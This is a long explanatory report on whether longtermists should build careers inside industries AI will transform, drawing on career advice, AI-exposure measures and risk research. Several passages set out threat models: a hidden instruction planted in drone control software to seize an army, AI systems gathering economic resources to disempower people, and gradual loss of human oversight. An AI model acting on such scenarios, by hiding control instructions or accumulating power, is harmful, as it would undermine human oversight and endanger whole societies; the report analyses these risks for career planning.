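# Working inside industries that AI will transform, as a career for longtermists

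## What the career path is and where the idea comes from

Some people choose their work by how much it might improve the long-term future. Most of the career advice they read points them towards direct work, meaning a job whose main task is to reduce risks from artificial intelligence, whether through safety research, AI policy, or running an organisation that does these things. Another option is to join an industry that AI is likely to change, such as banking or medicine, learn how it works from the inside, and prepare for the problems AI will bring there. This option has no established name, so this report calls it the industry path. It also has no standard text, so the case for it has to draw on career advice written mostly with other jobs in mind, research into AI's effects, and the history of industries that faced a new technology earlier.

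### The ideas behind it

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It starts from the idea that people born centuries from now matter as much as people alive today and may vastly outnumber them. This bears on someone's choice of job only if a person working now can make a lasting difference. That claim is harder to believe, because the effects of most work fade within years.

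Career advice for longtermists usually starts with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The effects would not fade, so even a slight reduction in their probability would be worth a great deal to everyone who might live later. Longtermists can also work on problems other than existential risks.

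Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers. It grew out of a student talk at Oxford in 2010 and is named after the length of a typical working life, 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-founder Benjamin Todd discussed what to compare when choosing between jobs, including the good a job does in itself, career capital and personal fit.

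Career capital is the stock of skills, reputation, contacts and savings that increases what a person can achieve later. Todd calculates that someone who spends a year becoming 20 per cent more productive makes up for that year after four or five years of work. He concludes that the investment makes sense even for people who plan only five years ahead because they expect AI to change everything. On his numbers, though, they would barely break even, and learning an industry well can take much longer than a year.

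Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a particular job. Todd measures it relative to the other people who might do that job. A gifted hospital manager who doesn't enjoy mathematics may well do more good running a hospital than struggling in a research laboratory.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. A surgeon who beats an almost equally good candidate to a post will save many lives, but her counterfactual impact is only the small difference between the two of them. *Bottlenecks in AI safety*, an essay for people in competitive industries who worry about AI, argues that individual counterfactual impacts need not add up to the group's total. It is therefore a mistake to assume that, because thousands of people already work on the problem, one more can expect about one part in thousands of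 the impact. If losing any one of its ten members would end a project, each member's counterfactual impact is the project's entire impact, whereas the person chosen from a hundred equally good applicants for a post may have almost none. The essay uses this point to encourage people to leave their industries for AI safety, but the point applies equally to someone who would be the only person at a power company thinking about a certain kind of failure.

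Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into a problem, relative to its size. The first people to work on a neglected problem can choose the most useful things to do, and those who come later take what is left. Todd infers that anyone who wants the biggest impact should seriously consider staying one step beyond what others already accept, even if that makes them look crazy. This reasoning makes an industry that longtermists have ignored look attractive, but neglectedness depends on everyone's effort. Hospitals and banks employ many people to work on safety, fraud and breakdowns, and their work makes those problems less neglected even though few of them will have heard of longtermism.

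### A definition and five hard cases

A person is on the industry path when three conditions hold:

- AI is likely to transform the industry.
- The person builds real expertise in that industry.
- The person's aim is to prevent or soften problems that matter for the long-term future.

An insider is someone whose job gives them working knowledge of an industry and some say in its decisions, though real jobs are less clear-cut. People on this path build expertise to become insiders.

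A security engineer at a bank is on this path if she studies how attackers could use AI to bring down payment systems and tries to get her bank and its peers ready in time. This assumes that a collapse of payments could do the kind of lasting damage longtermists care about, which needs its own argument. The same engineer might instead be using the job to build career capital for direct work elsewhere, in which case anything she learns about banking is incidental. 80,000 Hours' *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, a list that Arden Koehler compiled in 2020, suggests a plan of this kind, taking a security job in government or at a large technology company and later moving to a project in a more pressing area.

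A lawyer who automates her own firm knows her trade and works in a field that AI is changing. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* includes law among the white-collar fields where entry-level positions will probably struggle while a class of managers overseeing AI agents grows. But she is not on this career path, because her goal is a more productive firm. She could join it by changing her goal, for instance by telling the people who decide how far courts may rely on AI drafting what she has learned about its failures. She would then need to explain why that work matters a century from now.

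A radiologist on a standards committee is a doubtful case because the stakes may be too low. AI is reshaping her job without removing it. Todd points out that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and that their employment has risen despite long-standing predictions that it would fall. So radiologists are still there to judge the machines, and the committee gives her a say well beyond her own hospital. Misread scans do terrible harm to patients, but health services can notice the errors and correct them. However good her motives, she meets the definition only if the committee's decisions have larger consequences. For example, other fields might copy its rule on when a machine may act without a doctor. Otherwise she is doing valuable work for ordinary moral reasons, and longtermism adds little to the case for it.

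A chip designer is harder to place, because chips are an input to AI as well as a product that AI helps to design. Koehler's list gives four examples of how a hardware expert might help:

- forecasting AI progress, for which computing power is a fairly measurable input;
- advising governments on the manufacture of specialised chips and the trade in them;
- enabling AI projects to prove how much computing power they are using, so that others can believe their commitments;
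- advising safety-minded AI laboratories on hardware and meeting their needs.

All four concern risks from AI in general, not problems within the chip industry. A designer who works mainly on one of them has moved into direct work, whoever employs her. A designer who works on ordinary products, and learns the trade so that she can spot and use such openings, meets all three conditions. Many people would gradually move from one position to the other over a career.

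AI is transforming the AI industry too. Todd reports that people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI find their tools doing more and more of the work independently. A safety researcher at such a company is in direct work, but an accountant there is not, and on a literal reading she could claim to be on the industry path. It makes more sense to leave her out, because the path is meant to combine an understanding of AI with knowledge that AI specialists lack, such as how loans, hospital wards or power grids work. An AI company already has AI specialists, and the accountant may be helping to speed up the technology that worries her. Koehler lists non-technical roles at AI laboratories as a separate option and warns that some could have "a veneer of contributing to AI safety" while doing little to prevent bad outcomes. The warning also applies to people in other industries, since almost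 anyone in a changing industry can describe their job as preparation.

### Direct work, donating and self-protection

Unlike someone doing direct work, an insider has an employer who pays her to approve loans or keep the power on, so she doesn't need a funder who shares her view of the future. She reduces risk through that job or alongside it. But she spends most of her hours on things that will not matter in a hundred years. Many longtermists think this is a bad trade-off and would rather she worked on AI risk full time.

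Earning money to donate is a different plan, though it can lead someone to work at the same company. Todd, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), said that money lets people turn their own labour into someone else's. His example was METR, an organisation that measures how close AI is to automating AI research. METR had told him it had about thirty excellent projects but only enough staff to do one or two of them in the next quarter. A trader who funds another of these projects reduces AI risk without needing a view on the future of trading. One way to tell the two plans apart is to imagine moving to an unrelated industry at the same salary, where an insider would lose most of what she has built and a donor would lose nothing.

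The industry path is easiest to confuse with protecting one's own job, because both start with similar steps. The main practical tip in *How not to lose your job to AI* is to learn to use AI on real problems, which most people can do in their current job. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* recommends skills that are quick to learn relative to their value, transferable, and likely to gain value as AI spreads, including those organisations need to deploy it. An insider wants those skills too. The two aims conflict when the safest course for the industry is bad for her. For example, she may have to hand a task to a machine that does it more reliably than she can, or insist on a slow manual backup that makes her department look inefficient.

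### Where the idea comes from

Todd was urging people to consider working on AI by 2016, but the earliest clear precursor of the industry path is the entry on AI hardware in Koehler's 2020 list. For that list, 80,000 Hours asked six advisers which careers they thought people undervalued, and sorted the answers under fourteen headings. The argument for gaining expertise in AI hardware is that if AI is an especially important technology, and hardware is an important input to it, then people who understand the hardware will have chances to help, "even if we can't foresee exactly the form they will take".

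That is a respectable bet, but its premises only give a reason to expect that hardware experts will have influence. They do not establish which uses of that influence would be good, and 80,000 Hours admitted that it had found no research setting out specific strategies in the area. The argument also does not transfer as it stands to industries that AI does not depend on the way it depends on chips, such as hospitals. The argument for working in a hospital would have to start with how AI affects the industry, show what harm follows, and add the premise that this harm is grave and lasting.

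Another entry in the same list suggests that people early in their careers think about which countries will be especially influential in a few decades, and build expertise on those countries now. This is closer to the industry path, which mostly applies the same idea to industries.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised longtermists to think less about particular jobs and more about aptitudes. These are broad abilities, such as running organisations or communicating ideas, that a person can develop in many ordinary workplaces and later apply to longtermist goals. For people building organisational skills, he thought that performing well mattered more at first than the employer's mission. Those who never found a job working directly on longtermist goals could still donate, spread ideas and stay ready to switch. Karnofsky knew that a late switch could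 be hard, with a large loss of pay and status. But he guessed that people who excel at their work and are truly prepared to move often have a higher expected impact than people who do not excel in a seemingly top-priority career.

This makes years in an ordinary company a respectable choice, but for reasons unrelated to the industry. A project manager can learn the craft as well in cosmetics as in electricity supply. Of Karnofsky's aptitudes, only the political and bureaucratic one is close to the industry path. Someone with this aptitude rises within a government, or an institution such as the World Bank, by doing well by the institution's own standards, and then uses the position to give the long term more weight in its decisions. An insider at an insurer or grid operator would do much of the same.

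Karnofsky's 2023 list of jobs that could help the arrival of powerful AI go well had no category for industries outside AI. It covered AI safety research, information security, other roles at AI companies, government and think tanks, political campaigns, forecasting, careers spent helping other people into such work, and a few unproven projects for people who need little guidance. The list shows that attention was on these jobs. It is only weak evidence that he had considered and rejected the idea of working in other industries, since he expected his views to change a lot from year to year.

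80,000 Hours (2025) then announced a narrower focus on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) because it believed that most of the very best careers now involved helping the transition to such AI go well.

By May 2026 Todd was describing the transition much more broadly. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he said that people face something closer to a transformation of every part of society, "like the Industrial Revolution, but happening 10 times faster", though they tend to think of AI as a technical problem for technical researchers. He still ranked loss of control over AI systems as probably the most important and neglected risk, but he added extreme concentrations of power, engineered pandemics, the legal status of AI systems and the slow loss of human influence over institutions. So he wanted many kinds of people, including managers, accountants,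 communicators, policy staff, lots of lawyers, and even historians and economists.

Todd's comparison supports the industry path better than his advice does. If AI is going to change every part of society within a few years, some of the serious problems will presumably appear where no AI safety organisation has staff. But the specialists he calls for would mostly leave their fields, since he describes how they can retrain in months and apply to organisations that work on AI risk. He suggests that people who stay donate, explain the issues to others and build political support for a pause in AI development, none of which uses what a nurse or an engineer knows about her industry. He comes closest to the industry path when he remarks in passing that people who want to focus on global health should think hard about how AI might affect it.

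Asked on The Cognitive Revolution about applying AI skills to causes such as global poverty, Todd agreed that most industries use AI far less than they could. But he did not think closing that gap was the best use of a career for someone who takes AI seriously. To help the global poor, he would rather work on an agreement between the major countries not to race for AI and to share its benefits.

Nobody appears to have proposed this exact career path. The closest proposal is a 2026 essay, *Don't just aim for Frontier Labs*, by Emile Delcourt, a security specialist at a software company. Delcourt argues that every organisation that adopts AI needs people responsible for its safety, and he calls the belief that safety work ends with the manufacturer the "factory-gate fallacy". His best evidence is precedent from aviation and banking. Airlines must run their own safety programmes even though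 Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft, and in 2011 American regulators told banks to manage the risk that a quantitative model is wrong or misused, even if an outside vendor built it. Such rules are good evidence that the users of a risky technology need their own experts, but not that longtermists in particular should take those posts. Some of the posts are also already filled. Delcourt cites a survey of more than 670 professionals in which about 77 per cent of organisations were already working on AI governance, though he considers much of that work shallow.

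His proposal also differs from the industry path in the people it involves. Delcourt mostly has in mind people who already understand AI safety and could take that knowledge into a bank or a hospital, whereas an insider is distinguished by knowledge of the bank. The larger difference is in the aim. Delcourt applies a time discount to existential risk from AI, arguing that complete control over the future, especially the future of people alive today, is hard to achieve, and he wants some resources to go to harm happening now. He bases an organisation's safety staffing needs on the number of people its AI affects each week, which measures present reach and gives little indication of how long any damage would last. For the worst cases, such as AI that helps someone cause a pandemic, he concedes that no precaution by the organisation using a model could undo the harm, so the safeguards have to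 come from the laboratories that build it.

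## Why problems inside an industry could affect the long-term future

Delcourt's case for safety staff in banks and hospitals rests largely on the harm AI is doing now. A longtermist who plans to spend her career in one of those industries needs a longer argument, because she has to get from her employer's problems to the distant future. That argument has five premises:

1. AI will transform the industry within the person's working life.
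2. Some of the resulting problems will have lasting effects, or effects on the scale of a whole civilisation.
3. An insider can foresee those problems early enough to act.
4. The industry will not solve them unprompted.
5. One more motivated insider changes the outcome.

All five premises have to hold for the same industry and the same problem. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 17 per cent. That could still justify a career if the stakes were high enough, but someone who finds every premise plausible can easily be too confident in the conclusion.

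Premises 2 and 4 need testing first, because if either is false, longtermists have little special reason to choose this career. If the damage would be repaired within a few years, longtermism adds little reason to prevent it. If the industry would have prevented the damage anyway, nobody needs to join the industry to prevent it.

### How harm in one industry could last

Most of the damage that a new technology does to an industry fades within two generations, as firms go bankrupt, workers retrain or retire, and regulators rewrite the rules. Longtermists therefore need a standard for judging which problems are big and durable enough to affect the long-term future.

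*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a looser standard than existential risk. It calls a development a "grand challenge" if people's decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of all life originating on Earth by at least 0.1 per cent. Expected value is the average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. The percentage is measured on a scale from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. A regime that permanently seized 1 per cent of all resources would count, even though it would leave most of humanity's potential intact. A worldwide tyranny that had a tiny chance of falling to a revolution would also count.

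By this standard, an insider could do something important for the future without preventing extinction. But 0.1 per cent of everything is an enormous amount, and few decisions within a single industry will meet that standard alone. More often, the industry will be one part of a challenge that also involves governments, AI developers and other industries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many such challenges to arrive close together. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide, while they estimate that the total mental work done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. They argue that once AI can do research as well as people, it could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Institutions would not speed up to match. They compare this to living through the past century's technological changes while everyone is awake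 for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, thirty years' worth of new technology would arrive while a regulator spent three years writing a rule.

An industry could be part of a problem this serious in at least four ways. The simplest is that someone misuses a product it sells. Suppose AI makes it much easier to work out how to produce a dangerous pathogen. An attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. The companies that sell these control a chokepoint, meaning a step the attacker cannot easily avoid. Makers of synthetic DNA are the best-known example, but a supplier of laboratory equipment may be in the same position. Its checks on customers may date from a time when very few people could do harm with its products. If nobody at the company notices that this has changed, it will fill the attacker's order.

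These suppliers can stop an attack even if they use no AI at all, which Delcourt overlooks in saying that safeguards against a pandemic have to come from AI laboratories. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, best known for their view that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, argue for such defences in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They think it is brittle to rely on restricting AI models, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather spread defences across society, with better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids. Their worry about relying on one barrier also applies within an industry, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier.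 A single company's checks therefore do little until its competitors adopt them too.

How much an industry's problems matter for the long-term future depends on the worst cases. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and European civilisation recovered. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an engineered disease could spread faster and kill nearly everyone it infects, so that one release could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared. A cyberattack on a national power grid could also kill a great many people, but the country would probably rebuild within years. A grid engineer who wants to give a longtermist reason for her work has to explain how a blackout could do permanent damage, for example by turning a crisis between nuclear powers into a war.

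Companies can also cause lasting harm through a series of decisions that each look sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters and shoppers influence them deliberately. Citizens also have a less visible influence, because a state that depends on their work and taxes has good reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more. If AI did most of the work everywhere, other countries could come to resemble those states.

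In banking, the process might begin when one bank lets an AI system approve loans without a human check. That bank can then decide faster and more cheaply than its rivals, so they do the same. Since everybody expects the job of loan officer to disappear, banks stop training people for it, and after ten years hardly anyone could do the job or tell whether the system was doing it well. Banks then hand over larger decisions, such as which industries to finance. Each system does what its owner asked, but together they move money towards whatever earns the most. As fewer people live on wages, the most profitable investments less and less often produce things people want to buy. The banks spend part of their profits lobbying against rules that would slow them down.

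Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes that could occur even if no AI system disobeys anyone. In the milder one, people stay rich but lose their say in how the economy develops. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford either.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "banks no longer employ loan officers" to "nobody can reverse this". Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual remedies come under the same pressures as the banks. For instance, a government could tax AI profits and share out the money, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies people organise, rebel against a technology or change their minds about it, so the process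 may stop, split or reverse.

This is a good objection to any suggestion that the slide is inevitable, but it applies less well to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider resistance and give reasons why it might fail. One of their examples supports both sides. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes, with terrible results, yet many countries eventually restricted smoking. The delay was disastrous but not permanent. AI would be different only if people lost the means to fight back before they decided to use them. That is possible, but nobody has shown it to be likely. If Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on who resists and when, the choices of people inside banks matter more than they would in a steady slide.

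Concentration of power could more plausibly be permanent. Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, all of whom can refuse an order or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this check by doing those jobs with complete loyalty. The defence industry would then matter a great deal, because a company that writes the control software for military drones helps determine whose orders they obey. A foreign hacker, a politician or one of the company's own staff might plant a hidden instruction that transfers control to someone else. With a largely automated army, that person could seize a country with very few accomplices. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died or his supporters lost faith, but a regime run by AI could store a perfectly loyal system and keep replacing its workforce with copies of it.

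Relatively few industries have much to do with this danger. Food retail, for example, has little obvious connection to it. Besides defence, the obvious industries that do are chips and data centres, which MacAskill and Moorhouse want distributed across democratic countries so that no single group controls them all.

Finally, early standards and laws can last because people build other systems around them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that decisions from the internet's early years still shape it, including its basic protocols and Section 230, the American law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Payment companies face a comparable choice about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision. When an agent buys something, the payment network needs a way to record whose agent it was and who pays for any mistake.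 The first standard for this will probably suit the firms that write it. Shops, banks and software developers will then adapt their systems to it, and a few years later any change to the standard will require them all to change their systems together.

A standard can last without mattering much, though. Countries have kept incompatible plugs and sockets for generations, with little harm. A payment standard would matter to longtermists only if it helped determine something large, such as whether people can trace an AI system acting without permission and cut off its money. Space law has a clearer link to the long-term future, because rules on asteroid mining could become the precedent for dividing up resources far beyond the solar system. The last significant treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in 2025, expected major new agreements by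 about 2027. If they are right about the timing, anyone who wants to influence those rules from inside the space industry needs to be working there already.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

Even a grave and lasting problem may not be worth a career today. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a sceptical argument that would rule out nearly all the work described so far. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is misaligned, with goals that conflict with ours, it will take over and nothing anyone did in banking will matter. If it is aligned, it will solve banking's problems better than any banker could. On this view, alignment is therefore the only problem worth working on now.

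They agree that this is true of some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand helps only until AI can search much faster, and the earlier work then hardly matters. They also see limited value in preparing now for technologies that will probably arrive late, such as machines that build things atom by atom, but they would still like a few people to become experts in them.

Other problems cannot be left for later AI to solve, most obviously those that arrive before any AI able to deal with them. For example, people could seize power using only moderately capable AI. They would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to reverse the coup.

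Sometimes the chance to prevent a problem comes well before the problem itself. Treaties and institutions take years to set up, and some bargains are only possible while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign. Similarly, competing drone manufacturers might accept a strict rule about who can override their software while each still fears that a rival will dominate the market.

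Early work can also affect who benefits from better AI, and how soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that purchasing rules or data privacy concerns will stop officials from using advanced AI at a critical moment. Hospitals could have the same trouble in a pandemic. Clearing those obstacles takes years of dull work by people who understand the rules.

By these tests, fixing a hospital's wasteful appointment system can wait, even if a lot of money is at stake. Checks on dangerous laboratory orders are urgent because people may misuse AI before AI is good at stopping them. The gradual loss of human influence is harder to judge because it has no obvious deadline. In banking, the deadline might be the retirement of the last staff who could check an AI system's lending decisions themselves. Aligned AI would not necessarily solve this problem, since Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss to happen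 even while each system follows its instructions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call for at least some people with deep knowledge of each challenge. This supports becoming an expert in space law or biosecurity, but it is a much weaker reason to work in an industry with no clear link to any challenge on their list.

The sceptic also argues that an AI takeover would make all this work useless. That is true, and it lowers the value of the work in proportion to the chance of a takeover. Someone who puts that chance at 60 per cent should value work on other problems about two-fifths as highly as someone who puts it at 1 per cent, because the work would be useful in 40 futures out of 100 instead of 99. Someone who puts it at 90 per cent should value the work about a tenth as highly. If she also thinks the only remedy is not to build superintelligence, she should probably spend her career trying to stop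 anyone from building it.

Work inside an industry may also make an AI takeover harder. Qureshi (2026) notes in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that AI systems would be more likely to gather the resources to disempower people if they already held crucial roles in the economy. A grid operator that can still run its network by hand denies them one such resource, even if its engineers only meant to guard against ordinary software faults.

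### Whether industries would solve the problems anyway

Companies already spend a lot on avoiding trouble, so anyone who claims that an industry will neglect a serious problem has to explain why. The usual explanation is externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the business. Suppose a power company can spend $20 million on protecting its control systems from AI-assisted attacks, which would cut the chance of a regional blackout by one percentage point. The blackout would do $10 billion of damage, so the protection is worth $100 million to society. But the company would lose only $500 million in repair costs and missed sales, so the protection is worth $5 million to its shareholders, which is less than the $20 million it costs.

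Competition makes matters worse, because a company that pays for protection has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to gradually weaken human oversight of AI in particular, since firms with strict oversight will be slower than those without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even conscientious firms may lower their standards to keep up.

Most executives also have little reason to think far ahead, because they stay in a post for a matter of years and standard financial methods give almost no weight to distant losses. A company that discounts the future at 8 per cent a year treats a billion-dollar loss thirty years from now as a loss of about $100 million today, and the same loss a century from now as less than $500,000.

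Qureshi says that existing incentives do not necessarily favour work on the most serious risks from AI, and cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours that only a few thousand people focus on the most important ones. That figure presumably leaves out most people in ordinary safety and fraud jobs, so it probably overstates how neglected these risks are within industries.

The law already closes part of the gap. If courts make the power company pay for the harm it causes, a blackout will cost it far more than $500 million. But its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $1.5 billion, the protection is worth at most $15 million to them, so they still won't spend the $20 million.

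Compulsory insurance could do better. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 billion would save $100 million in expected claims if its client installed the protection, so it could offer a much lower premium. But insurers rely heavily on past claims to set prices, and a new kind of attack has none. They also try to limit their exposure to disasters that would hit many clients at once, which are the ones longtermists worry about most.

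Regulators can require the spending. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety rules already slow the riskiest uses of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, for example, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. They also cite the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply.

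That was a sensible response to a harm that everyone could see and that markets largely reversed the same day. Nobody could learn in the same way from an engineered pandemic that killed most people, or from a coup that could never be undone. Industries tend to deal with problems that they have met before, that hurt their own customers, or that courts can award damages for. They are worse at handling rare, new problems whose victims are strangers or not yet born. Many problems that could affect the distant future are of this kind, so there is more reason to expect industries to neglect them.

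But this argument is narrower than a general complaint that businesses are short-sighted. A new security engineer at a bank, for example, should assume that her colleagues are handling ordinary fraud, and should look for a failure that has never happened before and would ruin people who aren't the bank's customers.

There is some evidence that even well-understood defences are underfunded. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe the US government's record on making society more resilient to AI misuse as underwhelming. They suspect this is because resilience needs many agencies and organisations to act together, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order. However, they also report that defensive work against cyberattacks is starting in many industries.

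### What changes if AI spreads slowly

A more basic difficulty is that MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends heavily on speed, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Electric generators had been common for nearly 40 years before they made much difference to productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 ways organisations use statistics to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple methods that were decades old. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, so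 Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has to rest mainly on the history.

Part of their explanation is that each industry has to learn for itself, because much of what an organisation knows is not written down and mistakes can have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic made to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. Someone who knew how a ward works might well have noticed this.

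If they are right, knowledge of a particular industry becomes more valuable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their view that benefits and risks arise when people use AI, not when they develop it, so organisations and individuals have many opportunities to influence the result. But their view also removes much of the longtermist's reason to hurry. Over several decades, regulators can learn from mistakes, courts can settle who is liable, and most bad standards can be replaced before they do lasting damage. An insider's work would be useful in the same way that such work has been during every industrial change. The guide also warns that the social effects of technology are hard to predict even a few years ahead, which is a problem for any plan that depends on foresight.

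Misuse is the main exception. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that their argument about slow adoption does not cover it, because an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. Slow adoption may even make misuse more dangerous. If criminals can use a new model within days but a hospital needs years to change its security, the hospital is exposed in the meantime. So the argument for working on defences at a hospital, a power company or a laboratory supplier holds whether AI spreads quickly or slowly, but the argument for joining a bank to prevent a gradual loss of human control is much less urgent if the change is slow.

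Others reject the forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly and the advice not to prepare for risks that are still some way off. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on a discussion forum, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Rapid improvement in AI models does not settle the matter, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even then. The disagreement is largely about whether AI could do the reorganising that took factory owners 40 years. If it could, the comparison with electricity would no longer hold, and a person starting in an industry today might have only a few years to learn it.

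## Which industries count as key

A key industry is one that AI is likely to change soon and whose failures could do lasting or very large harm. How soon AI changes an industry depends partly on the tasks its workers do, so economists try to predict the change by measuring exposure, the share of an occupation's or industry's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. High exposure is the usual evidence for premise 1, that AI will transform the industry within a person's working life. But a longtermist can't choose an industry by exposure alone, because exposure scores are a rough guide to the change and don't measure the potential harm.

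### How researchers measure exposure

Most researchers start from an American government database that breaks about 900 occupations into roughly 18,000 tasks. They rate AI's ability to do each task and average the ratings within each occupation. They then rate each industry by averaging the ratings of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each.

Suppose a loan officer has five tasks that take equal amounts of time. A rater gives 1 to a task that a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could greatly speed up by itself, 0.5 to a task where it would also need extra software, and 0 to a task where it would be little help:

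- drafting letters to applicants: 1
- summarising an applicant's accounts: 1
- checking the application against the bank's records: 0.5
- visiting the applicant's business: 0
- negotiating terms in person: 0

The ratings add up to 2.5 out of 5, so the loan officer's exposure is 50 per cent. If her bank employs 60 loan officers, 30 clerks with an exposure of 80 per cent and 10 security guards with an exposure of 10 per cent, the bank's exposure is (60 × 50 + 30 × 80 + 10 × 10) / 100, or 55 per cent.

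The result depends heavily on what the raters ask. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, score tasks by how people use Claude. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) explains that a task scores 0 if Claude rarely receives it, 0.5 if people use Claude only as an assistant, and up to 1 if they hand over the whole task. If loan officers used Claude only for help with their letters, their exposure would fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, although neither the job nor the technology had changed.

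Measures of how exposed occupations are to AI can give very different results. Steele and Cruz compared seven of them across up to 872 American occupations. When GPT-4 rated how fully a language model could automate each task, the average exposure was 32 per cent. On the measure based on Claude data, it was 8 per cent. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, and the Claude data cover only one company's product in August and November 2025. The rest could be work that AI could do but is not yet used for, or work that GPT-4 wrongly rated as automatable. Someone deciding whether to spend ten years in an industry would want to know which, but can't work it out from the two averages.

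*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) gave an early ranking of whole industries, a few months after ChatGPT's release. It rated human abilities instead of tasks, using a crowd-sourced survey of how closely each of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, relates to what language models do. An occupation's score is the average of these ratings, weighted by how much the job uses and depends on each ability. Legal services ranked first among industries, followed by securities and commodities trading. Telemarketers ranked first among occupations.

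Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI replaces people or helps them. Judges ranked seventeenth on their list of occupations by exposure. That is a reason to expect AI to be good at some of what judges do, but not to expect any country to let AI sentence people.

Steele and Cruz give a more recent answer by averaging five measures. Their own measure uses data on what people ask Claude and ChatGPT to do. The other four use GPT-4's ratings of tasks, an earlier version of the 52 abilities, the wording of AI patents, and a 23-point checklist of what makes a task suitable for machine learning. Most jobs in law, finance, management, computing, engineering, education and office administration scored above the median. Most jobs in medicine and nursing scored below it.

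Averaging the five measures helps if they measure the same thing with different errors, but some of them barely agree. The patent measure ranks wastewater treatment operators as the most exposed occupation, while the checklist ranks mechanical drafters first and morticians second. The checklist also assumes that machine learning suits low-stakes tasks better than high-stakes ones. This assumption, which the newer measures drop, matters a great deal to longtermists because they care most about high-stakes tasks.

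Such an average also can't establish how much AI will change any occupation. The ranking gives only the order in which AI may change different kinds of work, and half of all occupations will always be above the median, however much or little AI advances.

Even a correct exposure score would not show what will happen to the people in a job. When cash machines spread through American banks, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, according to 80,000 Hours. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers kept rising for about two decades. It peaked in 2008, then fell as customers moved online. Steele and Cruz add that the work had also changed, because tellers in the new branches were there to sell investments and other products. Someone who correctly predicted in 1990 that machines would transform the job would still have been wrong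 to expect mass redundancies soon.

### What firms are doing with AI

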